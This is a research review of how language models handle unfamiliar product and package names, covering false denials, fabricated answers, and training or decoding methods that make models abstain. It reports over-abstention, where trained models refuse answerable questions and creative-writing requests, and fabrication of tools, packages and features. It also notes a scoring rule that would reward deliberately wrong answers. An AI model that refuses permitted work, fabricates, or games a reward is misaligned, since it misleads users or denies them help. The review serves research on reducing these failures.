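Suppose a model's training data ends in June, and a company launches a phone named the Tavrin 7 on 1 September. The answer "There is no Tavrin 7" is true on 31 August and false the next day. The model's weights are the same on both days, so without a lookup it gives each possible answer with the same probability. If it has a 90% chance of correctly denying the phone's existence in August, it has a 90% chance of falsely denying it in September. The answer "I don't know of a Tavrin 7, and my information ends in June" is true on both days.

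If a model can't tell new products from invented ones, it denies both at the same rate, so training it to deny more invented names also makes it deny more new products. The model sometimes has other clues. For example, a Tavrin 7 is more believable if the model knows of a Tavrin 6, and a user saying they just bought one is good evidence that it exists. But an invented name can follow the same pattern, and many questions include no information beyond the name.

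A model's denials also become less reliable as new products launch after its training cutoff. In the first section's hypothetical example, 90% of the names in users' questions were real, the model failed to recognize 2% of the real ones, and about 85% of the names it didn't recognize were invented. Now suppose that a tenth of the real names belong to products launched after the cutoff. The model still recognizes 98% of the older products, but it fails to recognize 11.8% of all the real names. Only about 48% of the unfamiliar names are then invented, so a flat denial would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

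With obscure products, the problem exists from the start. A model's weights may contain nothing about a gym that opened ten years ago because almost nobody wrote about it.

### Few tests count false denials

Measurements of how often models deny that real products launched after their training cutoff exist are hard to find. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* comes fairly close to measuring this.

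For this 2026 paper, researchers asked models whether each of 96 entities was real or fictional, pairing each fictional entity with a real one of the same type. They started the answer with "It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Each model gave the real entities an average probability of being real between 94.6% and 96.3%. These averages can't show how the models treat new or obscure entities, and the question didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

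The researchers also trained 25 models on documents that presented a false fact as true, one fact per model. This training reduced the average gap between real and invented entities from 0.938 to 0.620, but the models remained just as confident that the real ones were real. Training can therefore make invented things more believable without making real things less so. The experiment didn't test whether training a model to reject invented names would make it reject real ones too.

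*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar test with 50 real entities. The researchers discarded any real entity that the model rated as more likely to be unreal than real. This makes sense for studying how a model's beliefs change, but it removes every false denial before the test starts.

Brzezinka's test on obscure athletes counted abstentions rather than denials, and Dasu and colleagues didn't compare well-known packages with obscure ones, so neither directly tests whether models deny that new or obscure products exist. A direct test would pair products launched after a model's training cutoff with invented names in the same style, and count "it doesn't exist" separately from "I don't know it". Testers would need new products for each new model.

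### When the user describes something new

Telling a model about a new product usually helps, but the model may still fall back on what it learned in training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of recent changes to Python libraries and asked for code that used them. They collected 270 changes from versions released after December 2023. The changes covered 97 new functions, 128 functions with changed names, parameters or return types, and 45 functions that developers had removed or advised against, each with a recommended replacement. SciPy, a scientific computing library, accounted for 118 of the changes.

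The 11 models were GPT-4o mini and ten open models from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1 families. Their training data ended in 2023, and all are long out of date. In one condition the prompt included only a short description of the change, and in the other it also included the official documentation.

| Result | Share of | Description only | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code adopted the change at least partly | All outputs | 74.64% | 92.87% |
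| Code ran | Outputs that adopted the change | 42.55% | 66.36% |
| Code adopted the change and ran | All outputs | About 34% | About 58% |

The first two rows are averages that give the three kinds of change equal weight. The last row comes from adding up the counts for each model.

When given documentation, models used about 97% of new functions but only 87% of changes to existing ones. The documentation apparently worked better for introducing a new name than for changing a detail about a familiar one. If the same holds for ordinary products, giving a chatbot current documents would correct its claims about whether a product exists more reliably than its claims about the product's features.

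Ashik and colleagues then asked the models to reason first and check their code afterwards. Among outputs that adopted the change, this raised the average share that ran to about 74%. Of all 2,970 outputs, 195 still failed to adopt the change. Of these, 42.1% omitted it, 16.4% used only the old function, and 12.3% mixed old and new. Only about 19 failures involved new functions. Invented functions made up 63% of those, or about 12 in 1,067 outputs.

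These breakdowns are approximate. GPT-5 mini labeled whether each output had adopted the change, and its labels differed from human labels on 8.6% of a sample of 1,000. That is more than the 6.6% of outputs it labeled as failing to adopt the change, so some of the 195 may be misclassified.

Another 781 outputs adopted the change but didn't run. Of these, 26.6% used wrong parameters and 16% relied on behaviour that the function doesn't have. Errors unrelated to the change caused 47.9% of the failures.

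In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to use `unique_values`, a function that the NumPy library added in 2024. The model had the documentation and never denied that the function existed, but it wrote code as if it didn't, calling the older `unique` function and using `unique_values` as a variable name.

### Declining to describe obscure things

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on real people, businesses, paintings and other things from Wikidata. Each model answered 1,500 questions, each asking for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts. Models were instructed to say they couldn't answer if they didn't know the subject well enough.

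The researchers compared each answer with the subject's Wikipedia description to check whether the model had described the right thing. The table shows how often models abstained and how often they failed this check. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Abstained, of all questions | Failed the check, of answers given | Failed the check, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
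| GPT-oss-20B | 55.93% | 49.56% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.67% | 7.69% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.40% | 13.01% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.20% | 43.64% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10.07% | 8.20% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.53% | 60.21% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.40% | 21.62% | 21.5% |

A model can abstain instead of fabricating with little loss of correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right thing for 38.8% of the questions. On the rest, Llama abstained much more often than Gemma and fabricated about half as often.

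The trade looks worse for GPT-5-mini. It described the right thing for about 46% of all questions, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1-mini, an earlier small OpenAI model that almost never abstained. If the two models learned about equally much in training, GPT-5-mini's abstentions prevented about 18 fabrications per hundred questions, but also about 32 descriptions of the right thing. That assumption may be wrong, however, and some of those 32 abstentions could have been sensible, since a model can recognize a company without being able to give the three facts requested. Even when GPT-4.1-mini described the right thing, it got 38% of the requested facts wrong or left them out.

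GPT-oss-20B abstained most often, yet about half of the answers it gave failed the check. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't mean a model abstains on the right questions.

The check matched human judgments on only about 78% of sampled answers, so small differences between models mean little. The scoring could also reward false denials, because a reply that a real business doesn't exist would probably count as an abstention, which earns one point out of three. All the subjects also had Wikipedia descriptions, which most small businesses lack.

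### What developers tell models about unfamiliar names

Developers can warn a model about the limits of its knowledge in a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it was the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its chat products, according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company publishes one version for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. These prompts don't apply to the API, so a shop that uses the API to build a chatbot on Claude has to write its own.

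Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) gives the English text of the September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026. The prompt instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later developments that it can't verify without search. The February and April prompts, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, contain much the same rule. The September prompt also tells Claude to say it doesn't know a name, figure or fact, rather than guess, when it has "no real basis" for one.

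The rule about later claims is easiest to apply when the user mentions a date. A model can't tell from a question with no date, such as "What does the Tavrin 7 cost?", whether the phone is new, obscure or invented. The instruction not to guess covers all three cases, if the model can tell it is guessing.

*Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), an unofficial copy of a prompt for chats with web search, tells Claude to search before answering questions such as "does X exist" and not to draw overconfident conclusions from a lack of search results. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain when asked about invented names, probably because it finds no matches. A search for a small business with no website might also find no matches.

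### Questions about the developer's own products

A model is itself a product that usually launches after its knowledge cutoff, so Anthropic includes Claude's name and a list of current models and apps in the prompt. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, the list ends with a statement that Claude's "product knowledge ends here" and that details may have changed. For anything not on the list, Claude should send the user to Anthropic's website or to the Claude inside that product. For questions about prices or message limits, Claude should say it doesn't know and link to the support site. Under the unofficial prompt for chats with search, Claude should instead look up the answer in Anthropic's documentation.

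Anthropic has also tried to stop Claude Opus 5 from falsely denying that access to two other models was suspended. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May, so it could easily have taken a question about the suspension for a false rumour. Anthropic added the dates to the system prompt and told Claude to confirm the events, with the note that "it doesn't deny the suspension happened" (*Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Willison reads the notice as a way to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The notice doesn't show whether the model had ever denied the suspension, or how reliably it follows the instruction.

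Lists in prompts also go out of date. The July prompt for Opus 5 lists Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1, whose own prompt is dated 1 September. If Anthropic had written in the July prompt that it had no other products, a model still using that prompt in September would have had reason to deny that Fable 5.1 existed. Under the actual wording, the model should send the user to Anthropic's website.

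## Does training a model to abstain work?

Training can make a model fabricate far less, but the model usually also gives fewer correct answers. In the best test with invented names, one method led a small model to abstain on 22 more of every 100 questions about invented concepts, and on 15 more of every 100 answerable ones. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on products.

### Relabelling what the model doesn't know

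*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes the oldest of the main methods. The developer asks the model a set of questions with known answers, then replaces the answer with "I don't know" for each question the model didn't get right. The other answers stay as they are, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the whole set.

Zhang and colleagues' main version keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The model therefore still trains on facts it didn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found can cause errors. Another version needs no answer key. The developer asks the model each question ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure.

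The researchers trained three early open models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Afterwards the models declined 96–99% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 1–21% after ordinary fine-tuning. But this test had no questions about real concepts, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that "I don't know" training raised truthful replies about artificial entities from 92% to 98%, also with no real entities for comparison.

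*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison. Its method, Recall Rewrite, sorts individual claims, rather than whole questions, into known and unknown. A second model splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about each one. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

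They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 ordinary chatbot prompts, with and without this rewriting. The table shows how often each version abstained. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Unanswerable questions | Abstained on these | Abstained on answerable questions | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| About invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 32 → 40 points |
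| Real questions with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 27 → 32 points |
| About impossible relations between real things | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 45 → 42 points |

Selectivity improved a little for invented names, even though the method doesn't deliberately add any to the training data. Selectivity got slightly worse for false claims about real things, which most resemble questions about a feature that a real product lacks. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions were probably sensible, because a model this small doesn't know all the answers.

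Becker and colleagues also tested whether examples of refusals are enough. They built three training sets, each with the same 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers. The model refused to write 214 of 500 biographies when those other answers contained only claims it knew. It refused 13 when half the claims were unknown to it, and 4 when all of them were. A company that adds a few hundred "I don't know" examples to a fine-tuning set full of obscure catalogue facts may therefore see little benefit.

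The model trained with Recall Rewrite also refused some requests that needed no facts. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

### Ranking an abstention above a fabrication

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common version, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. To teach abstention, the developer pairs "I don't know" with a fabricated answer and marks "I don't know" as better.

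Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tried this on invented tools. A tool here is a function that a model can call, for example to look up the time. In one test, the model had no tools, but the user asked it to use a particular one. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Each test had 296 requests. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning to use tools, then tried two remedies on the version that reasons first.

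| Version | Fabricated with no tools | Fabricated or misused a tool with an irrelevant one | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to use tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with an instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

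Preference training reduced fabrication much more than the instruction did, but the model lost almost half of what it had gained on tool tasks. This happened even though some training pairs marked using the right tool as better than refusing when that tool was available. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing fabrication unavoidably makes a model less useful, but they tested only one instruction and one preference-trained model, which is not enough to establish that. The tests are also easier in one respect than questions about products, because the prompt lists every tool the model has.

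Models can be trained to do things other than abstain when they might otherwise fabricate an answer. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) also trains models to switch tools or ask the user for more information. A shop's chatbot could similarly learn to ask whether the customer meant a product with a similar name. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, notes that preference training can correct over-abstention from earlier fine-tuning, but can also increase it if too many of the preference pairs favour abstaining.

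### Giving abstention its own reward

Reinforcement learning usually scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model answers each training question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the average for that question more likely.

Suppose a model answers a question about a gadget's price four times, abstaining twice and giving two wrong prices. Each abstention scores 0 and each wrong price scores −1, so the average is −0.5 and training makes abstentions more likely. If the other two prices had been correct, the average would have been 0.5 and abstentions would have become less likely. An abstention scores above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. With only two rewards, the abstentions and wrong prices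 would all have scored −1, and the model would have learned nothing from the group with two wrong prices.

Wei and colleagues trained on questions from one factual benchmark and tested on that benchmark and three others. They also tried relabelling, which replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the model had failed a question in all 256 attempts. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B without documents to consult. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns.

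| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Relabelling | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model trained on relabelled data and the model trained with three rewards abstained about equally often, but the three-reward model was much better at abstaining on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It made 61% fewer errors than the original model and lost only about one correct answer per hundred questions. Qwen2.5 7B lost about four per hundred, while its error rate fell from 61% to 13%.

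Relabelling also did more damage outside factual questions. The untrained model solved 83% of a set of school maths problems, but the relabelled model declined to answer 91% of the set. The "I don't know" labels weren't the only cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also cut maths accuracy to 16%. The model trained with three rewards solved 85%.

The reward for abstaining determines how sure a model should be before it answers, much as a penalty for errors does. With these rewards for correct and wrong answers, an abstention reward of 2*t* − 1 makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*, as *TIAR* (2026) describes. Wei and colleagues tried three abstention rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, this time with documents supplied. The thresholds and the share of correct answers are calculated from their figures.

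| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% prevented about seven errors for each correct answer lost. Raising it from 50% to 75% prevented 3.6 errors per hundred questions but lost 6.1 correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the abstention reward controls this trade-off.

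Later methods vary the reward by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It estimates how often the model can answer each question and gives a larger reward for abstaining on harder questions. It lowers the reward if the model abstains too often overall. This responds to a common complaint, repeated in *KARL* (2026), that rewards for abstaining reduce fabrication but make models refuse too often.

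None of these results separates invented things from real ones the model doesn't know. In both cases the model has almost no chance of giving a correct price, so the reward trains it to say "I don't know". That answer is right in both cases, but rewarding it doesn't train the model to learn which products exist.

### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also state how sure it is and leave the decision to someone else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer along with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

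*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about a price. If it reports a confidence of 1, it earns 0.2 on average, and if it reports 0, it earns nothing. The honest report of 0.6 earns 0.36, the most possible. In general an honest report earns *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

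Some rules for scoring confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic rule, the honest report in this example would earn about −0.07, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would earn 0. The model could therefore gain by deliberately giving wrong answers.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with about ten paragraphs of text, some with the necessary information removed. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and from 0.46 to 0.21 on six other sets of questions.

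This reward doesn't teach abstention, because an honest answer never earns less than zero. Someone still has to choose the confidence below which the system withholds the answer. On the six other sets, the stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.68 for separating correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues' simulation suggests that a signal this weak can prevent most errors only by withholding many correct answers. The experiment didn't include invented names.

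### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer directly. These have no known answer, lack necessary details, depend on opinion, rest on a false premise or concern recent events that may have made the model's knowledge out of date. The researchers compared two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, to the ordinary models they were trained from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer generally made this worse.

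These models are long out of date, and the model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models, which wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. The paper proposes rewarding efficient reasoning as a remedy.

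Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce abstention. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3 7B from before and after reinforcement learning, and the later version refused 229 of 500 biographies, compared with 200 for the earlier one. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training a model to use tools directly did much less harm than training it to reason first. But the model that reasoned also learned to use tools much better, so the reasoning step may not explain the whole difference.

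In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) partly restored abstention in reasoning models by training on a single question. The question is about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. A frozen copy of the model receives the question with an instruction to answer if it can and abstain if it can't. The model in training receives only the question and writes 32 responses. At each token, the researchers compare the two models' probabilities, then adjust the weights of the model in training to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. After ten rounds, the trained model behaves much as if it always had the instruction.

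| Qwen3-8B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions correct | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 79.0% | 91.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

The instruction alone produced most of the improvement, and it worked better than training for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion weights. Training on the payphone question raised Qwen3-4B's abstention on unanswerable questions from 47% to 86%, while training on six other unanswerable questions gave results between 47% and 83%. The gain disappeared when Li and Gu added the missing rate to the payphone question, which suggests that the missing information mattered. But training on a different, fully answerable maths problem still raised abstention to 61%.

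This method might not work for products, and Li and Gu didn't test it on invented names. The payphone question visibly lacks a rate, but "What does the Lego Brickharp cost?" looks complete. The instructed copy can teach the model to abstain on the Brickharp question only if the copy already abstains on it. Li and Gu also warn that longer training makes the model abstain on more hard science questions, where gaps in its knowledge resemble gaps in the question.

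*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no training. The system counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in a model's reasoning and stops the reasoning when there are unusually many. The developer sets the limit using answerable questions, so that the system wrongly stops on at most, for example, 5% of them. The method can't help if the model invents a product without expressing doubt.

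### A training set for questions about products

A training set for products needs at least four kinds of example.

| Group | Example question | Answer to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known real product | Who makes the Nintendo Switch? | Nintendo |
| Obscure real product | What does the Python package `pywfm` do? | The correct answer if the model reliably knows it, otherwise "I don't know that package" |
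| Invented product | What does the Lego Brickharp cost? | "I don't know of a Lego Brickharp" |
| Real product with an invented feature | How do I turn on the Nintendo Switch's built-in projector? | "As far as I know, it doesn't have one" |

Leaving a group of products out of the training set lets the model learn a shortcut. Suppose the set contains 1,000 well-known products and 1,000 invented ones, and the developer accepts "It doesn't exist" for the invented ones. The model can then get everything right by following the rule "an unfamiliar name means the product doesn't exist". If the developer adds 1,000 obscure real products that the model doesn't know, the rule is wrong a third of the time. "I don't know that name" is still right for both the obscure products and the invented ones.

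| Missing group | Shortcut the model could learn | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known real products | Always abstain | Over-abstention |
| Obscure real products | An odd or unfamiliar name means nonexistent | False denials of small firms' products |
| Invented products | Every named product exists | Replies such as "I don't know its price", which imply that the product is real |
| Invented features | A familiar product means it's safe to answer | Fabricated features, like the Soundslice importer |

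These are predictions, and no experiment seems to have tested them by removing the groups one at a time. The prediction about invented products is perhaps the weakest, since Recall Rewrite increased abstention on invented concepts without deliberately including them.

The groups also have to look alike. If all the invented names are odd words like "Airsicol", the model can learn to recognize odd spelling. The set therefore also needs invented names made of ordinary words, near misses of real names, and invented products from famous companies. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes matching the questions by having a model replace the name in a real question with a fictional one of the same type, leaving every other word unchanged.

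Each real product should also appear with real and invented features, or the model could learn to say no whenever someone asks about a feature. Each group needs some questions that ask whether something exists and some that assume it does. If only invented products appeared in questions beginning "Is there", the model could learn to say no to any question worded that way.

Developers can sort real names by how often they occur in a large body of text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) counted company names and other kinds of name in the text its test models were trained on. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind, and the median invented name appeared no more than twice. But the model may know a rare name, so developers should still ask it about each product several times, as in relabelling.

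The same questions would also work for reinforcement learning, as long as the grader counts false denials as errors.

### Does the training carry over to products?

Some abstention training carries over to new subjects. Wei and colleagues' model improved on three sets of factual questions it hadn't trained on, and training on Li and Gu's single arithmetic question increased abstention in history and graduate-level science. Abstention training may also carry over to products, because the internal features that Ferrando and colleagues found respond to several kinds of name. Training might connect those features to abstention for all of those kinds at once.

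But the training can carry over unevenly to other topics. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their models' confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones on topics left out of the training. On one set of facts, R-Tuning scored 77 with the largest model, compared with 64 for ordinary fine-tuning, but with the middle-sized model it scored 75 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 78. In Brzezinka's test, Gemma-4-12B was far more cautious about people than about cities. So a model that has learned to be cautious about one subject, such as footballers, could well still give careless answers about phone plans.

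Training on one kind of task can also cause unwanted behaviour on another. After Yin and colleagues trained a model only on school maths, it made up nonexistent tools more often. One relabelled model, trained on factual questions, declined most maths problems.

How abstention carries over to real but obscure products is harder to judge, since abstaining is often right if the model knows nothing about them. *It's All Training* (2026) tested a model trained entirely on synthetic text written from a limited set of source topics. The model abstained on 20% of real subjects from those topics and 67% of other real subjects. OLMoE, a general model, abstained on only 7% of the second group, and about 81% of the claims in its answers were correct. A chatbot trained mainly on one company's catalogue might likewise abstain on most products from other companies, which would suit the company's own shop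 but not a general assistant.

No one seems to have published results for a model trained to abstain on people or trivia and then tested on products. Bang and colleagues' invented shops and brands would be a convenient test if someone added matching real ones, to check that the model abstains only on the invented ones.

No one seems to have trained a model on direct questions such as "Is there a product called X?" and then tested it on questions such as "What does X cost?", which presuppose that X exists. Good results on direct questions might not carry over, because many models already answer those fairly well but still fabricate answers to presupposing questions. Training on presupposing questions seems the safer choice, since customers mostly ask those. Most published experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, so it is unclear how large the gains or losses would be in today's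 strongest models.

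## Can a list of real names be used to train out or block invented ones?

A list of real names can be used to train out or block invented names of software packages. A developer can use a package registry to label the names a model produces, then train the model to produce fewer invented ones, or block the model from writing any name that isn't on the list. In the best training result, one small model's rate of invented names fell from 21% to under 3%. Blocking cut the rate to zero inside installation commands. But a name on the list may still belong to the wrong package, and neither method teaches a model to reply that no such package exists.

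### Early remedies and their cost

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. For retrieval, they built a database of 65,000 statements about what the 20,000 most popular Python packages are useful for, and added the five statements closest to each question to the prompt. For self-refinement, they had the model check whether the packages it had named were valid and, if it rejected any, answer again without them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they took the answers from their main experiment, filtered out every invented package and trained the models on the remaining 560,000 samples. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

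| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to call every name valid. Fine-tuning helped most but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, DeepSeek Coder's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. When another team retested the same fine-tuned models in 2026, DeepSeek Coder's score fell by about as much as before, but CodeLlama's fell from 18.3% to 4.3%. Much of the damage probably occurred because the training examples all asked for lists of packages and nothing in the training protected the models' other abilities.

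### Adaptive Unlearning

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective kind of training called Adaptive Unlearning. The model writes code for a task, then answers one question about which packages the code requires and another about which would be useful. A program checks every package name in the answers against a saved copy of PyPI's list and sorts the answers' tokens into real package names, invented package names and everything else.

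Suppose the answer recommends `matplotlib`, a real plotting package, and `quickplot`, an invented one. Training should make `matplotlib` more likely and `quickplot` less likely, and leave the commas and the rest of the text alone. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, therefore has three parts:

loss = 1.00 × L(real) + 1.25 × L(invented) + 1.00 × L(other).

L(real) and L(other) are both the standard pretraining loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. Reducing L(real) makes the real names more likely. L(other) applies to text the model wrote itself, so reducing it mostly reinforces what the model would have written anyway. An early version of the method left out L(other), and the model's coding ability got much worse.

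For an invented name, let *r* be its current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The formula in the paper simplifies to

L(invented) = ln(1 + *r*^β),

where β controls how strongly training suppresses the name. Take β = 1. At the start *r* is 1 and the loss is 0.69. Once the name is ten times rarer the loss is about 0.10, and at a hundred times rarer it is about 0.01, so there is little left to gain from pushing further. An older method, gradient ascent, simply minimizes the logarithm of the name's probability. Every further tenfold drop then reduces the loss by the same 2.3, and the training can go on changing the weights until it damages the model's other abilities.

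Training also changes which names the model invents, so a fixed set of examples would soon be out of date. In each round, the current model writes new answers, the program labels them, and the model trains on them several times. At the end of training, 13.8% of names were still invented with one pass over each batch, 4.0% with 14 passes, and 5.7% with 20.

A model could also learn to avoid invented names only for the exact wording of its training prompts. To prevent this, when a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the prompt in a way that should still call for the same packages. Every rewording starts from the original prompt, so changes don't build up. Six rewordings per prompt lowered the final rate from 10.7% to 3.9% (another passage in the paper gives 12.7% for the version without rewording). With ten rewordings, the rate was 6.3%.

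The researchers tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models. Coding scores are averages over four sets of programming problems.

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4 | 73.2 |

On the smaller model, the rate of invented names was 12.1% when training only reinforced real names and 12.4% when it only suppressed invented ones. Doing both worked much better. On the larger model, suppression alone brought the rate down to 7.1%, close to the full method's, but the average coding score dropped to 62.0.

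The larger model uses only about 2.4 billion of its 16 billion weights for any one token. Spracklen and colleagues suspect that this scattered the training signal and caused the loss of about four points, but they didn't test that explanation.

Their measurements also only partly support their claim that the effect is confined to package recommendations. In the 7B model, the output probabilities diverged greatly from the original model's on package questions (1.42, where 0 means no change) and very little on code (0.08). The divergence on general instructions was 0.99, much closer to the figure for package questions than to the one for code.

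The test was also narrow. The researchers trained the model on 20 prompts, chosen because its original answers to them mixed real and invented packages, so the starting rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The 40 test prompts were ChatGPT's rewordings of those prompts, two for each. The result therefore shows that the improvement holds when the prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to a programming task the model hasn't trained on.

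### Does the training extend to new tasks?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this better with a similar method called BOUND, in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. They also used PyPI to label names and a loss that reinforces real names, suppresses invented ones and limits other changes. They found the five weight matrices that most affected the choice between real and invented names and trained a small add-on for each, instead of retraining the whole model. They trained on 50 prompts at a time and tested each of three open models on 409 to 934 others. For every prompt, more than half of the original model's answers had named an invented package.

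| What the model was asked for | Invented before | Invented after |
|---|---|---|
| A list of packages, training prompts | 44.6% | 9.0% |
| A list of packages, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Installation commands, new prompts | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Code, new prompts | 26.2% | 22.8% |

A good part of the improvement carried over to new tasks where the model was again listing packages, but very little carried over to imports in code. That is a problem because developers ask for code far more often than for lists of packages. Adaptive Unlearning might have the same weakness, since its main rates come from the two questions about packages and not from the code itself.

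The same experiments show that a low rate of invented names can be misleading. On Llama 3.1, ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts brought the rate in installation commands down to zero, but only because the model stopped naming any packages, including real ones.

Either way, the trained model has to separate real names from invented ones using its weights alone. Fifty prompts can't teach it hundreds of thousands of package names, and if Guo and Li's theory about limited memory is right, it will always mistake some invented names for real ones. A system that keeps the list outside the model doesn't have this limit.

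### Blocking invented names as the model writes

Constrained decoding is a way of using such a list while the model is writing. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The system sets the probability to zero for each token that can't lead to a permitted output, then scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of the permitted tokens.

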